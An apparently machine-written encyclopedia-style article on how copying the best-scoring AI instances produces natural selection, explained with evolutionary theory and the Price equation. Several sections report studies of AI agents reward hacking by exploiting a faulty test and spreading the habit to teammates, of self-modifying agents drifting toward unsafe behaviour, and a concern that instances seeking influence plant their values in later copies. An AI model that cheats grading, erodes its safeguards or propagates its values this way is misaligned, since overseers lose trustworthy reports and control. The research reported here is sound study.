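# Selection among learning AI instances within a deployment

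## Learning instances, copying and the conditions for natural selection

Selection among learning AI instances can arise when an operator runs many copies of one AI model, lets each copy keep learning from its own work, and then duplicates the best performers and shuts down the others. Over repeated rounds, the population comes to resemble its most successful members, much as a herd comes to resemble the animals a breeder keeps. The theory comes from evolutionary biology. This raises a safety question because the operator selects copies by a measured score, and traits that nobody meant to encourage may spread along with high scores.

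The idea of selection among learning copies predates any AI system that could carry it out. In January 2010 Carl Shulman gave a seminar in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, about intelligent programs that would be easy to copy and whose copies would then diverge. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, described a procedure for selecting among emulations, which are software that mimics a human brain closely enough to do a person's work. An experimenter would teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation in different ways, test them all, build the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest to free the hardware. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, later applied the biologists' conditions for natural selection to AI agents in general, and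 argued that competition would favour selfish ones. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper on how AI systems model their own identity, lists a pressure towards persisting and spreading among the forces now acting on these systems, and rates those forces as comparatively weak so far.

### One checkpoint, many instances

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. A checkpoint is a saved set of those weights. To serve customers, an operator loads the same checkpoint onto many machines, which answer requests at the same time.

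Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that a single graphics processor can handle several conversations in parallel, and that one conversation can pass from a server in New York to another in Texas and a third in California. Counting machines is therefore not enough to establish how many separate things are running. To ask which things, if any, might be minds, they distinguish the model (an abstract function fixed by its architecture and weights) from the physical instance (hardware running the model) and the virtual instance (the model as it runs through one conversation). Questions about selection need a unit that lasts longer than a conversation, because many AI agents now keep files from one conversation to the next. Here, an instance is one running copy of a model together with whatever it has learned or stored since it was started, and a deployment is all the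 instances that one operator runs from one released model.

Two benchmarks show how much of an agent can be stored outside the model's weights. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) gives each agent a new private folder, writes a description of the agent's identity into it once, and then opens 32 separate conversations that share only the saved state. The weights never change, so any identity that persists across the conversations is held in the saved state. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tests whether agents carry over a habit of agreeing with their users. It clones all its workers from one frozen baseline and allows each to write files during a first chat of five turns. It then wipes the conversation history, scratchpads and caches and asks three more questions in a new chat, so anything that survives from the first chat has come through the files.

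Most discussion of AI models still assumes that they don't learn after release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence, in which developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it, and every interaction after that starts fresh. Frozen instances can still give different answers to the same question because a language model picks its words partly at random, but this doesn't change the model. An instance with frozen weights and no memory can also pick things up during a conversation, such as a customer's name, but it loses them when the session ends. Copying such an instance means starting another one from the same checkpoint, which the operator could have done without looking at any instance's results.

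### Three levels of continual learning

Continual learning is lasting change in a system's behaviour from experience after release. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort its mechanisms by where the change is kept:

- In-context learning: the system accumulates information over the turns of one session, and this alters its later replies in that session. Nothing carries over to the next.
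- Storage-based learning: the system writes to an external store, such as a memory file or a folder of notes, and reads from it in later sessions. The weights stay as they were.
- Parameter-based learning: experience after release changes the system's own parameters, usually the weights.

They express the common structure as a formula. After each turn, the system has an internal state *z*, which may include past messages, stored notes and weights. Its answer to an input *x* is a random draw from a probability distribution *p*(· | *z*, *x*). In a frozen system, *z* stays fixed after release, so the distribution varies only with *x*. In a learning system, *z* changes, so the distribution of answers to the same question can be different a month later. The definition excludes one-off fine-tuning by a user and new versions from the developer, because neither is a continuous adaptation to experience.

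The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the word more narrowly, for changes to the weights but not to memory, reasoning that an operator can delete a bad document but has no reliable way to remove a bad pattern from a network. That difference matters a lot for repair but much less for selection, since a copied folder of notes passes on its contents as surely as copied weights do. The broader definition also covers what operators can already do. Pacchiardi and colleagues describe memory features as widely used and weight changes after release as still a matter of research.

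An operator can run storage-based and parameter-based learning separately for each user, or pool all experience into a single shared system. With full pooling, every instance has the same lessons, so there are no learned differences for selection to act on.

### Lewontin's three conditions

Biologists have a standard test for whether a population will evolve by natural selection. It goes back to the geneticist Richard Lewontin. In slightly modernised words, Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, required:

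1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differences in reproduction: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Inheritance: parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to future generations.

While all three conditions hold, the population will change. The conditions do not specify a mechanism of inheritance, and Lewontin remarked that cultural transmission would work as well as Mendelian genetics. They also do not require a struggle over scarce resources. For example, two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster than the other.

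Natural selection does not require living things either. Lewontin cited experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA molecules in a test tube, with an enzyme that copied them and occasionally made mistakes. When the experimenters added a substance that interfered with copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0, so the mutant would take over the mixture. Lewontin wrote that "any entities in nature that have variation, reproduction, and heritability may evolve."

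Later writers criticized the wording. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, observed that reproductive success need not be inherited, as long as the trait is. If tall individuals leave more offspring in one generation and height is inherited, average height rises, even if height makes no difference to reproductive success in the next generation. Godfrey-Smith also required that the trait cause the difference in reproductive success. If tall individuals have more offspring purely by accident, the population changes, but not through selection on height.

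In the same article, Godfrey-Smith allows natural selection to act on variation that is directed, even adaptively directed, though selection then explains less of the result. Natural selection could therefore act on what AI instances learn, even though learning, unlike random mutation, tends to aim at improvement. Godfrey-Smith also does not treat the line between natural and artificial selection as theoretically important within biology. This is relevant to AI instances because an operator who picks winners might be said to be practicing artificial selection.

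### A support desk with 1,000 instances

Suppose a company runs its customer support with 1,000 instances, all started from one checkpoint. Each learns on the job by keeping its own folder of notes on what worked. Every week the company ranks them by a selection criterion, the measured score it uses to decide which instances to copy. This might be the share of customers who mark their problem as solved. The company copies the 100 best instances ten times each and ends all the others. The copies fill the 1,000 places for the following week, and the process repeats.

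Variation appears within days. The instances start out identical, but Pacchiardi and colleagues note that instances of one release diverge as they meet different users, tasks and tool outputs. One instance has spent the week on refunds and another on broken routers, so their notes differ. Inheritance is close to perfect at the moment of copying, because the copy receives the whole folder. Reproduction is highly unequal, since an instance leaves either ten copies or none.

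So the desk meets all three conditions if the notes affect the scores. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 instances have written themselves a note to ask for the order number first. If the note makes no difference, about five of them should reach the top 100, and making ten copies of each brings the total back to about 50. If the note helps and 20 of them reach the top 100, 200 instances carry it the following week, so its share rises from 5% to 20% in one round of selection. An instance can also reach the top 100 because its customers happened to have easy problems, and copying it then spreads whatever its folder contains, whether or not it helped. How far a population changes therefore depends on how strongly traits are associated with copying, which the Price equation expresses exactly.

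If the same desk runs with frozen weights and no notes, the scores still differ at the end of the week, since some instances drew easier customers and some were lucky in their wording. The company still ranks the instances, copies 100 and ends 900, so some leave ten copies and others none. But the 900 it ends are identical to the 900 it creates, so the population is the same on the second Monday as on the first. Learning within a session does not change this, because those sessions are over by the time the company ranks the instances. The result would also be the same if the company let its instances keep notes but restarted every one of them from the checkpoint before copying.

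In an intermediate case, the company could start frozen instances with ten different sets of instructions and copy whichever set scored best. This is a kind of selection, but it stops once every instance on the desk has the same set. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, compares this sort of filtering to pouring gravel through finer and finer sieves, which gives the same result as using the last sieve alone. Cumulative selection needs a constant supply of new variation, and earlier gains must persist while new ones arrive. Arthur illustrates the difference with a lock of 23 lettered wheels, adapted from Richard Dawkins. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10^25 years to hit the right phrase, but leaving each correct wheel in place and spinning only the rest would take about ten minutes. The learning desk has what it needs for the faster kind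 of search, since each week's instances add notes to the folders they inherited, as long as the new notes do not crowd out the useful old ones.

### Copying, keeping and sending more work

"Favouring the best instances" can mean several things in practice, and only copying clearly satisfies Lewontin's conditions.

Suppose instead that the company keeps its 100 best instances running, ends the other 900 and replaces them with fresh instances from the original checkpoint. No instance now has offspring. Godfrey-Smith discusses a biological parallel he calls culling, in which disease kills some members of a population and the hardier type becomes more common, but nobody reproduces. He doesn't count this as natural selection proper, but concedes that where to draw the line is partly a matter of decision. Bourrat (2014), in *From survivors to replicators*, disagrees, using simple simulations to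 argue that natural selection can occur without heredity or reproduction. Papale (2020), in *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction*, offers a compromise in which a minimal form of selection needs only differences that affect fitness and some memory in the population, while the full form, which can build adaptations, also needs the population to regenerate. Papale argues that without regeneration, a population will most likely die out before its members can accumulate useful changes.

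That last argument is weaker for software, which does not age and can keep learning as long as the company pays for the hardware. But if the company only keeps an instance running, a good lesson stays in the instance that learned it. Suppose one instance in 1,000 finds a better way to handle refunds. Ten weeks later, it is still the only one with the method, unless others discover it themselves. If the company instead copies the top 100 each round, and instances with the method always make the top 100, ten instances have it after one round, 100 after two and the whole desk after three. Keeping instances still counts as selection in a weak sense, because it leaves the desk with a mix of veterans and beginners.

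Sending the best instances more work changes even less, at least at first. The desk still has the same 1,000 members. Customers meet the favoured instances more often, and those instances gain experience faster, but no type becomes more numerous. This practice can turn into copying, however. One stored folder can serve many conversations at once, so an operator with a popular instance will be tempted to open parallel sessions from it. These sessions remain one instance as long as they all write back to the same folder, but once they keep separate folders, they become several instances with a common ancestor, and the company is selectively copying its favourite even without a weekly ranking.

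## How instances of one model come to differ and what their copies inherit

The instances on the support desk kept everything they had learned in folders of notes, so copying an instance meant copying its folder. Other agents can change in more places. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) represents an agent at step *t* as (Θ, M, T, W), where Θ is the model's parameters, M its memory and context, T its tools and skills, and W the workflow that routes work between its components. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to the journal *PNAS*, Rana and Singh (2026) give a similar list of things that can persist and be passed on: prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies. A difference in any of these places matters for selection only if it outlasts the session and is copied along with the instance.

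### Carriers of learned differences

The context consists of the instructions, conversation so far and tool output that a model can read during one session. Contexts diverge between instances within minutes because customers write different things. A context normally ends with its session, but an operator who has stored the transcript can load it into a second instance, which carries on from the same point. Whether a copy inherits a habit picked up in conversation therefore depends on how the operator makes the copy.

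Memory files, like the support desk's folders, outlast the session, and copies inherit them. The same is true of skills, which are saved routines, often runnable code. Even instances with similar tasks can end up with different memory files and skills, because each one decides what to save.

How much ends up in the files varies widely between systems. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent whose underlying model never changes. Everything it learns goes into its harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, memory and tools. A component called the Refiner periodically rereads the record of the run and rewrites the harness's four editable parts, which are the system prompt, the memory, the skills and a set of subagents for specialised jobs. It does this without restarting the task. Each memory entry has a confidence score from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly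 confirmed), to keep a bad guess from steering later decisions.

Karten tested the system on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that hides the rules from the player. It scored 20.54% at a cost of $774, and 62% of its actions came from saved skills. Hermes, another agent harness running the same Gemini model, scored 8.25% at a cost of $5,674. Hermes also had memory and skill features, but it used only 0.07% of its 18,717 tool calls to save anything, and it kept rewriting the same search programs and grid parsers from scratch. It completed more levels, 70 against 64, but needed far more moves. Each agent played each game only once, so the exact scores should be treated with some caution. An operator who copied the Hermes agent because it completed more levels would have copied very little of what it had worked out.

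Some harnesses also filter the changes they keep. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a scheme in which an optimizer proposes a change to the harness, and an evaluator accepts it only if it finds that the changed harness improves current work, preserves what worked before and is valid. Under this scheme, a small selection process runs inside each instance before the operator ranks the instances.

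An adapter is a small set of extra weights that an operator trains without changing the main network. Adapters trained on different experience diverge, and each lasts until someone removes it. Because the files are small, an operator can keep one for each customer and attach it to a shared model on demand. To copy an instance, the operator copies its adapter and attaches the copy to the same checkpoint. Rana and Singh, replying to an earlier article, agree with it that adapters, fine-tuned models and merged models should be treated as genetic material. They propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records for these and for prompts, memories and tool libraries.

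A full weight update changes the network itself, so two instances that train on different work end up with different weights. The change is permanent unless the operator restores an earlier checkpoint. A copy of the weights contains everything the training did, wanted or not, and nobody can simply read the weights to see what that was. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post in a series on learning agents, argues that most risks from continual learning are much worse when updates are opaque and can take an agent arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. As a counterpoint, the post notes that files are far easier to copy than weights.

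### What is running in late 2026

Instances of one model ordinarily come to differ through memory. Chat products save information about users between sessions, and coding agents keep project files and skills that later sessions read. Continual Harness takes this approach further, but it is a research system with results on games, first Pokémon and then ARC-AGI-3. Karten reports that it works best with strong frontier models.

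Weight updates from live use are at an earlier stage. Researchers have built a working prototype of a service that stores an agent's experience and keeps training on it in the background, while users reach the agent through a normal chat interface. This is still far from a thousand separately trained instances competing for places. A product that retrained one shared model on everybody's use would pool the learning, leaving selection no differences in weights to act on. An operator running the support desk's weekly ranking today would therefore most likely be selecting among files.

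It is unclear how long this will last. An informal survey of AI safety researchers, conducted alongside the series of posts on learning agents, received ten responses, one of which was submitted with a request to leave it out of the results. Every question was optional. Five of the seven people who answered thought there was less than a 50% chance that continual-learning agents would be widespread within three years. Yet four of six thought it more likely than not that the first transformative AI systems, meaning roughly those able to do most of the world's paid work, would be continual learners. Answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points. The sample is too small to show much about what the field believes, and part of the spread may come from the definition, which was interpreted in two comments as requiring weight updates.

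### Inheriting what a parent learned

Copies of an AI instance start with what the original had learned. This fits the theory, often associated with the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life. The theory fails for animals because what a body acquires in life mostly doesn't reach the egg or sperm, so a blacksmith's children don't inherit the strong arms that come from the work.

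The copy is also nearly exact. A copied folder matches the original to the last character, so notes that work well together stay together, whereas a child receives half of each parent's genes in a new combination. An agent can also choose its own changes, for example by drafting several versions of a skill, trying them and saving the best. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code.

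Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, built a mathematical model of how much faster this makes adaptation. Individuals choose between two actions, *a* and *b*. In each generation the environment favours one of the two, and only those who chose it leave offspring, *m* each. The environment favours *a* with probability *p*. If a fraction *f* of a lineage chooses *a*, its expected logarithmic growth per generation is

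log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

This is largest when *f* = *p*. A lineage that always chose *a* would die out the first time the environment favoured *b*, so it pays to spread the bets in proportion to the odds. The growth lost through any other value of *f*, which Lo and Zhao call growth regret, is

*R* = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*)).

Close to the optimum, regret grows with the square of the distance from it.

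In the paper's main example, *p* moves permanently from 0.40 to 0.60. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way, and the rest still follow the old one. The population can then adapt by three mechanisms:

- Darwinian: nobody's behaviour changes. The well-adapted lineage outgrows the other.
- Lamarckian: the maladapted lineage also learns. Each generation closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap and passes the improvement on.
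- Agent-directed: before each learning step, the agent generates *n* variants of itself. Each closes a random share of the gap, up to a maximum ρ, and an outside evaluator picks the best.

With λ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, cutting regret to 1% of its starting value took about 145 generations under the Darwinian mechanism, 22 under the Lamarckian, and 6.2 under the agent-directed one with a single variant or 3.9 with ten. The Lamarckian mechanism closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, so about a tenth of the original gap is left after 22 generations. Regret is proportional to the square of the gap, so it falls to about 1%.

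Most of the Darwinian delay occurs because the right behaviour is rare at the start. The waiting time grows as log(1/*q*)/Δ, where *q* is the initial share of the adapted lineage and Δ is its growth advantage, here about 0.08. If one in 10,000 starts with the right behaviour, the wait is roughly 114 generations. If *q* is zero, adaptation never happens under selection alone, because the model leaves out mutation. Learners don't have to wait for a rare type to spread. Once adaptation is under way, the two mechanisms work at similar speeds, with regret shrinking at a long-run rate of 0.16 per generation under selection alone and 0.21 with learning. Learning has the higher long-run rate only if λ exceeds 1 − e^(−Δ), which is 0.078 in this example, so the chosen value of 0.1 is only just high enough.

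Learning also weakens selection in this model, because the difference in growth between the lineages shrinks as the maladapted one catches up. Something similar should happen on a support desk where every instance eventually works out the same trick. If instances learn different things, selection still has differences to act on, but the model doesn't cover that case, since all learning and search in it are directed at a single target.

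When Lo and Zhao give the evaluator a wrong target, the agent approaches it just as fast as it would have approached the right one, and extra variants only get it there sooner. The population eventually recovers because reproduction in the model still depends on real success, but recovery can be slow. If the right value is 0.6 and the evaluator's target is 0.5, their formulas give a correction rate of about 0.04 per generation, against 0.82 for the agent's approach to the wrong value. A deployment would lack even this slow correction if the operator used the same faulty score to decide which instances to copy.

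### Spread between instances

AI instances can pick up traits from each other through shared memory or by reading each other's work, much as bacteria take up genes from unrelated neighbours. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives an early example from Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, in which several subagents share one instruction file while working on a task. The post predicts that future agents will share whole memory banks or weight updates, because talking to each other would be less efficient. An operator might, for instance, average the updates from all its instances.

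Sideways spread changes the effects of copying and deletion. A note in a shared file can outlive the instance that wrote it and reach instances that would never have made the top 100. Sideways spread also makes the instances more alike, so a ranking has fewer differences to select on. The post also includes a concern from the researcher Alex Mallen that an instance that wants long-term influence has a motive to plant its values in later instances, so such values should spread more than others. The evidence for this is thin so far and consists mainly of chatbot personas that persuaded users to repost their prompts.

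Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how readily reward hacking spreads by example. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid set programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to report any task they could not complete as specified. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' submitted code, usually labeled accepted or rejected.

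Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any example to follow. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted. When given that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

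Examples had a larger effect. When Vaid planted one accepted cheat in the record, cheating rose from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. When an honest agent gave a warning before the system had accepted the cheat, 20% cheated, compared with 82% when the same warning came after an acceptance. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

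Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and agents saw the code of six neighbours. Where honest agents kept quiet, the share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Vaid did not assign agents to these two groups at random, so the planted-record experiments are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

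Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem 70% of the time if they stayed in the same conversation, against 32% for a comparison group whose first record had been empty. Fresh agents given only their predecessor's written notes cheated 39% of the time, barely more than the comparison group. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. So the habit was mostly in the conversation context, and an operator who copied only the notes would have left most of it behind. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted, so it is unknown how often such a cascade would start in ordinary work.

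### Drift in agents that change themselves

Other habits do survive in files and weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports harmful side effects along each of the same four routes of change: model, memory, tools and workflow. The most striking memory result came from a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it distilled strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks, and 54.4% with those strategies in its context. Telling it to treat its memories as references, not rules, brought refusals back up to 66.9%.

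The behaviour of a simulated customer-service agent worsened more abruptly. It stayed safe for dozens of rounds, then deteriorated sharply at about round 60, shortly after the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. From then on, the agent associated refunds with good ratings. If the support desk had copied its highest-rated instances at that point, this one would have been a strong candidate.

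The workflow experiment by Shao and colleagues came closest to an operator's ranking, because it kept whichever workflow scored best on coding problems. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The winning workflow generated three answers and picked one, which seemed harmless. But the picking step tended to prefer the most detailed answer, and for a harmful request that was often the most dangerous one.

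Harmless experience can also cause this kind of drift. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents with frozen weights collect memories from harmless tasks only, and all seven models they tested became less safe. On one web-browsing benchmark, the share of harmful requests carried out rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Filling the same space with longer instructions had almost no effect, so the content of the memories was responsible. Memories of completed tasks show how to carry out requests and contain few examples of refusing them. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents also began refusing harmless requests.

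Later measurements also show safety declining as agents modify themselves, though by varying amounts. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), refusal rates in three model families fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 steps of self-improvement, with most of the loss in the first 200. *SEABench* (2026) recorded safety failures in 32% of attempts by self-evolving agents (1,105 of 3,435) and 24% of attempts by unchanged ones (833 of 3,435). According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), nearly all the evidence concerns text and code, and it is an open question whether an agent that changes without human input can preserve a safety property at all.

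An unsafe file doesn't always lead to unsafe behaviour. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tracked the skills saved by 21 combinations of agent and learning method, on tasks that included some malicious ones. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 caused harm in a new session. A copied instance can therefore carry a harmful skill for some time without showing it, and a week of good scores would not rule it out.

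Checking each update before saving it helps only partly. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the share of harmful updates that agents saved from 12.4% to 6.2%, but raised the share of improvements they missed from zero to 16.5%. The checks agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time. Failures to retain earlier abilities clustered in a few agents' histories, so the average could improve while some agents got much worse. An operator who ranks instances would then have large differences to select on.

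## How much copying the best performers changes a population

One round of copying on the support desk raised the share of instances with the note about order numbers from 5% to 20%. The Price equation, which George Price published in the early 1970s, is the general rule for such changes. It divides any change in a population's average into a part that comes from unequal copying and a part that comes from everything else, including learning.

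### The Price equation

*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation from definitions alone, so the derivation also applies to AI instances. Each instance *i* starts as a share *q*ᵢ of the deployment, which is 1/1,000 on the support desk. After the company copies some instances and ends the rest, the copies of instance *i* make up a share *q*ᵢ′. The ratio *w*ᵢ = *q*ᵢ′/*q*ᵢ is the instance's relative fitness. It is 10 for each of the 100 winners and 0 for the other 900, and it averages 1 because the shares always sum to 1.

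Now take any trait with a numerical value, and call it *z*ᵢ in the original and *z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ in its copies. The new mean is the sum of *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ) over all the originals. Subtracting the old mean leaves

Δ*z̄* = E(*wz*) − E(*z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*),

where E is an average over the original instances. Since *w* averages 1, E(*wz*) − E(*z*) is the covariance of *w* and *z*, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The result is the Price equation:

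Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

The covariance is the selection term. It is positive when instances with more of the trait leave more copies. The other part, the transmission term, is the average difference in the trait between copies and their originals, weighted by the number of copies each original leaves.

Let *z* be 1 for an instance that has the order-number note and 0 for one that doesn't. E(*z*) is 0.05. Twenty carriers left ten copies each, so E(*wz*) is 0.20 and the selection term is 0.15. Suppose that during the following week 20 of the 200 carriers delete the note, while 60 of the other 800 instances write it themselves. The transmission term is then 0.04, and the share of instances with the note ends at 24%. The equation doesn't include the score, because the score affects the population only through the number of copies.

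Gardner argues that the equation is useful as a definition of selection, not as a forecast. Critics have compared it to the footballer who plans to win "by scoring more goals than the other team", and Gardner replies that this is exactly what someone new to football needs to know. That seems right, but it limits what an operator can do with the equation. An operator can use it to break down last week's change, but predicting next week's requires an assumption about how traits affect scores. Frank's earlier article *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) acknowledges a related limit, that the equation in its most abstract form lacks the information needed to follow a population through several rounds.

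Where learning appears in the equation depends on when the count starts. On the desk's first Monday, all the instances are identical, so no trait can covary with copying and the selection term is zero. All the change over that week falls under transmission. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, splits the transmission term further:

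E(*w*Δ*z*) = E(Δ*z*) + Cov(*w*, Δ*z*).

E(Δ*z*) is the average amount the instances learned, here 0.05. Cov(*w*, Δ*z*) is the additional change from copying the instances that learned it, here 0.15. An analyst who counted from Monday and looked only at the first covariance would therefore wrongly conclude that there had been no selection. From here on, the count starts just before each copying, when learned differences are already traits of the instances.

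Frank calls learning heritable if the next generation receives the updated parameters, and nonheritable if it receives only the starting ones. The support desk's learning is heritable, but it would stop being so if the company restarted every instance from the checkpoint. Some training methods work much like the desk. Several agents learn separately, and the method periodically replaces a weaker agent with a copy of a stronger one.

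### Skill, influence and luck in one round

Suppose an instance's weekly score is the sum of its task skill, its influence on the grader, and luck. Task skill is how well it solves customers' problems. Influence is how good it is at getting customers to mark problems as solved, whether or not they are. Luck is everything unrelated to the instance, such as an easy run of customers. The three are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves), with variances of 1 for skill, 0.25 for influence and 1 for luck. Copies inherit skill and influence, which come from the folder of notes, but not luck.

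The variances add up to 2.25, so the score has a standard deviation of 1.5. In a normal distribution, the top tenth lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, a figure that breeders call the selection intensity. The 100 winners therefore beat the average by 1.755 × 1.5 = 2.63 points. Each part accounts for a share of that lead in proportion to its variance:

| Part of the score | Variance | Winners' lead | Passed on to copies |
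|---|---|---|---|
| Task skill | 1 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Influence on the grader | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Luck | 1 | 1.17 | 0 |
| Total | 2.25 | 2.63 | 1.46 |

If nobody learns anything new, the copies score 1.46 points above the old average, while the winners scored 2.63 points above it. The 1.17-point difference was the winners' luck in which customers they got, and the copies get different customers.

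The gain in skill is still large, putting the average copy at the 88th percentile of the old desk. Influence, which the company never measured and may not want, rises by only 0.29 points. But instances differed less in influence to begin with, so this rise takes the average to the old 72nd percentile.

Gardner notes that the selection term can also be written as the slope of fitness against the trait times the variance of the trait. This is 1.17 × 1 for skill and 1.17 × 0.25 for influence. The slopes are equal because the ranking counts a point of influence as much as a point of skill. Influence rises more slowly only because its variance is smaller. If the instances differed as much in influence as in skill, both would rise at the same rate.

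### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders had a shortcut for this calculation long before Price. The breeder's equation is

*R* = *h*²*S*.

The selection differential, *S*, is the chosen parents' lead over the average. The response, *R*, is the lead that shows up in the next generation. The heritability, *h*², is the share of the variance that parents pass on. On the desk, *h*² is 1.25/2.25, or 0.56, so *R* is 0.56 × 2.63, which is 1.46 again. If the instances had learned nothing, *h*² would be zero, because the winners' whole lead would be due to luck.

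Hajduk, Walling and colleagues (2020), in *The ‘algebra of evolution’*, derive the breeder's equation from the selection term of the Price equation and show that this requires strong assumptions. The trait must be the only cause of differences in fitness, or the calculation must include every correlated trait that also affects fitness. They consider this feasible in artificial selection, where the breeder decides which individuals reproduce, but much less so in the wild. In 26 years of data on 3,808 superb fairy-wren nestlings, heavier chicks were more likely to survive, and both weight and survival had a genetic component. Yet they found no evidence that genes for higher weight were associated with survival. Good seasons and good years seem to have produced chicks that were both heavier and more likely to survive, so the survival of heavier chicks did not make genes for higher weight more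 common.

A company that ranks instances by score chooses the trait it selects on, as a breeder does. To learn which notes led to high scores, however, it must infer causes from what it observes, as a bird-watcher does. An easy week could give an instance both a high score and a folder full of advice about easy cases. Unlike in the wren example, the copies inherit that folder, but it doesn't improve the next week's scores.

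*An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) shows that *R* = *h*²*S* holds for every selection rule only if both the inherited part and the noise are normally distributed. The same mathematics applies to asexual organisms, and therefore to copied instances.

Learned skills could easily break this condition. Suppose 1% of instances have found a method worth ten points, the rest have learned nothing, and luck adds a variance of 1 to the scores. Heritability is then about 0.5. If the company copies the top 1%, it picks exactly the instances with the method, and the copies keep the winners' whole lead over the average. If it copies the top 10%, nine-tenths of the winners are just lucky, and the copies keep about 36% of the lead. The breeder's equation would predict that they keep half in both cases. Selection also distorts an initially normal distribution, so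 the equation is more reliable for one round than for many.

### Fisher's theorem

When the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself, the selection term becomes the covariance of fitness with itself, which is its variance. This is the core of the "fundamental theorem of natural selection" that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. A variance can't be negative, so the theorem seems to guarantee that fitness always rises. Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025), in *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*, point out that when populations grow in discrete steps, the increase in mean fitness is the variance divided by the mean fitness. Fisher's version, which leaves out the division, is correct for instantaneous growth rates.

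The support desk will still have 1,000 places next week, so the average instance will again leave one copy. Someone who applied the theorem carelessly would wrongly expect mean fitness to rise from one copy to ten, because the number of copies per instance has a mean of 1 and a variance of 9.

Part of the error arises because most of the variance of 9 isn't inherited. *Genomic mutation rates that neutralize adaptive evolution and natural selection* (2012) stresses that the theorem applies only to fitness that parents pass on intact. Harris likewise finds, in a 2026 model of AI systems that design their successors, that the theorem fails when descendants differ appreciably from their parents. The rest arises because the competition has improved. About 36% of the copies would beat the old passing mark, compared with 10% of the original desk, but the company now ranks the copies against each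 other, so the mark has gone up.

Fisher knew about this second problem and called it deterioration of the environment. Gardner's *The purpose of adaptation* (2017) explains that the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness that natural selection causes directly. Biologists long misread it as a claim about the total change, which they first accepted uncritically and rejected only decades later, when simple models showed that average fitness can fall. In Gardner's example, selfish individuals do better than their neighbours, so selection favours them and, taken alone, raises average fitness. But everyone then has more selfish neighbours, and average fitness falls overall. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* (2021) splits the change in mean fitness into one part that equals the variance in fitness and another that arises because each type's fitness can shift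 as the population changes. Grafen's *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2020) adds explicit terms for the environment, population density, selection towards an intermediate optimum and the supply of new mutations. Only the variance part is sure to be positive, so an operator can't infer from the theorem that a deployment under selection is getting better at anything.

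### Why the gains shrink without new learning

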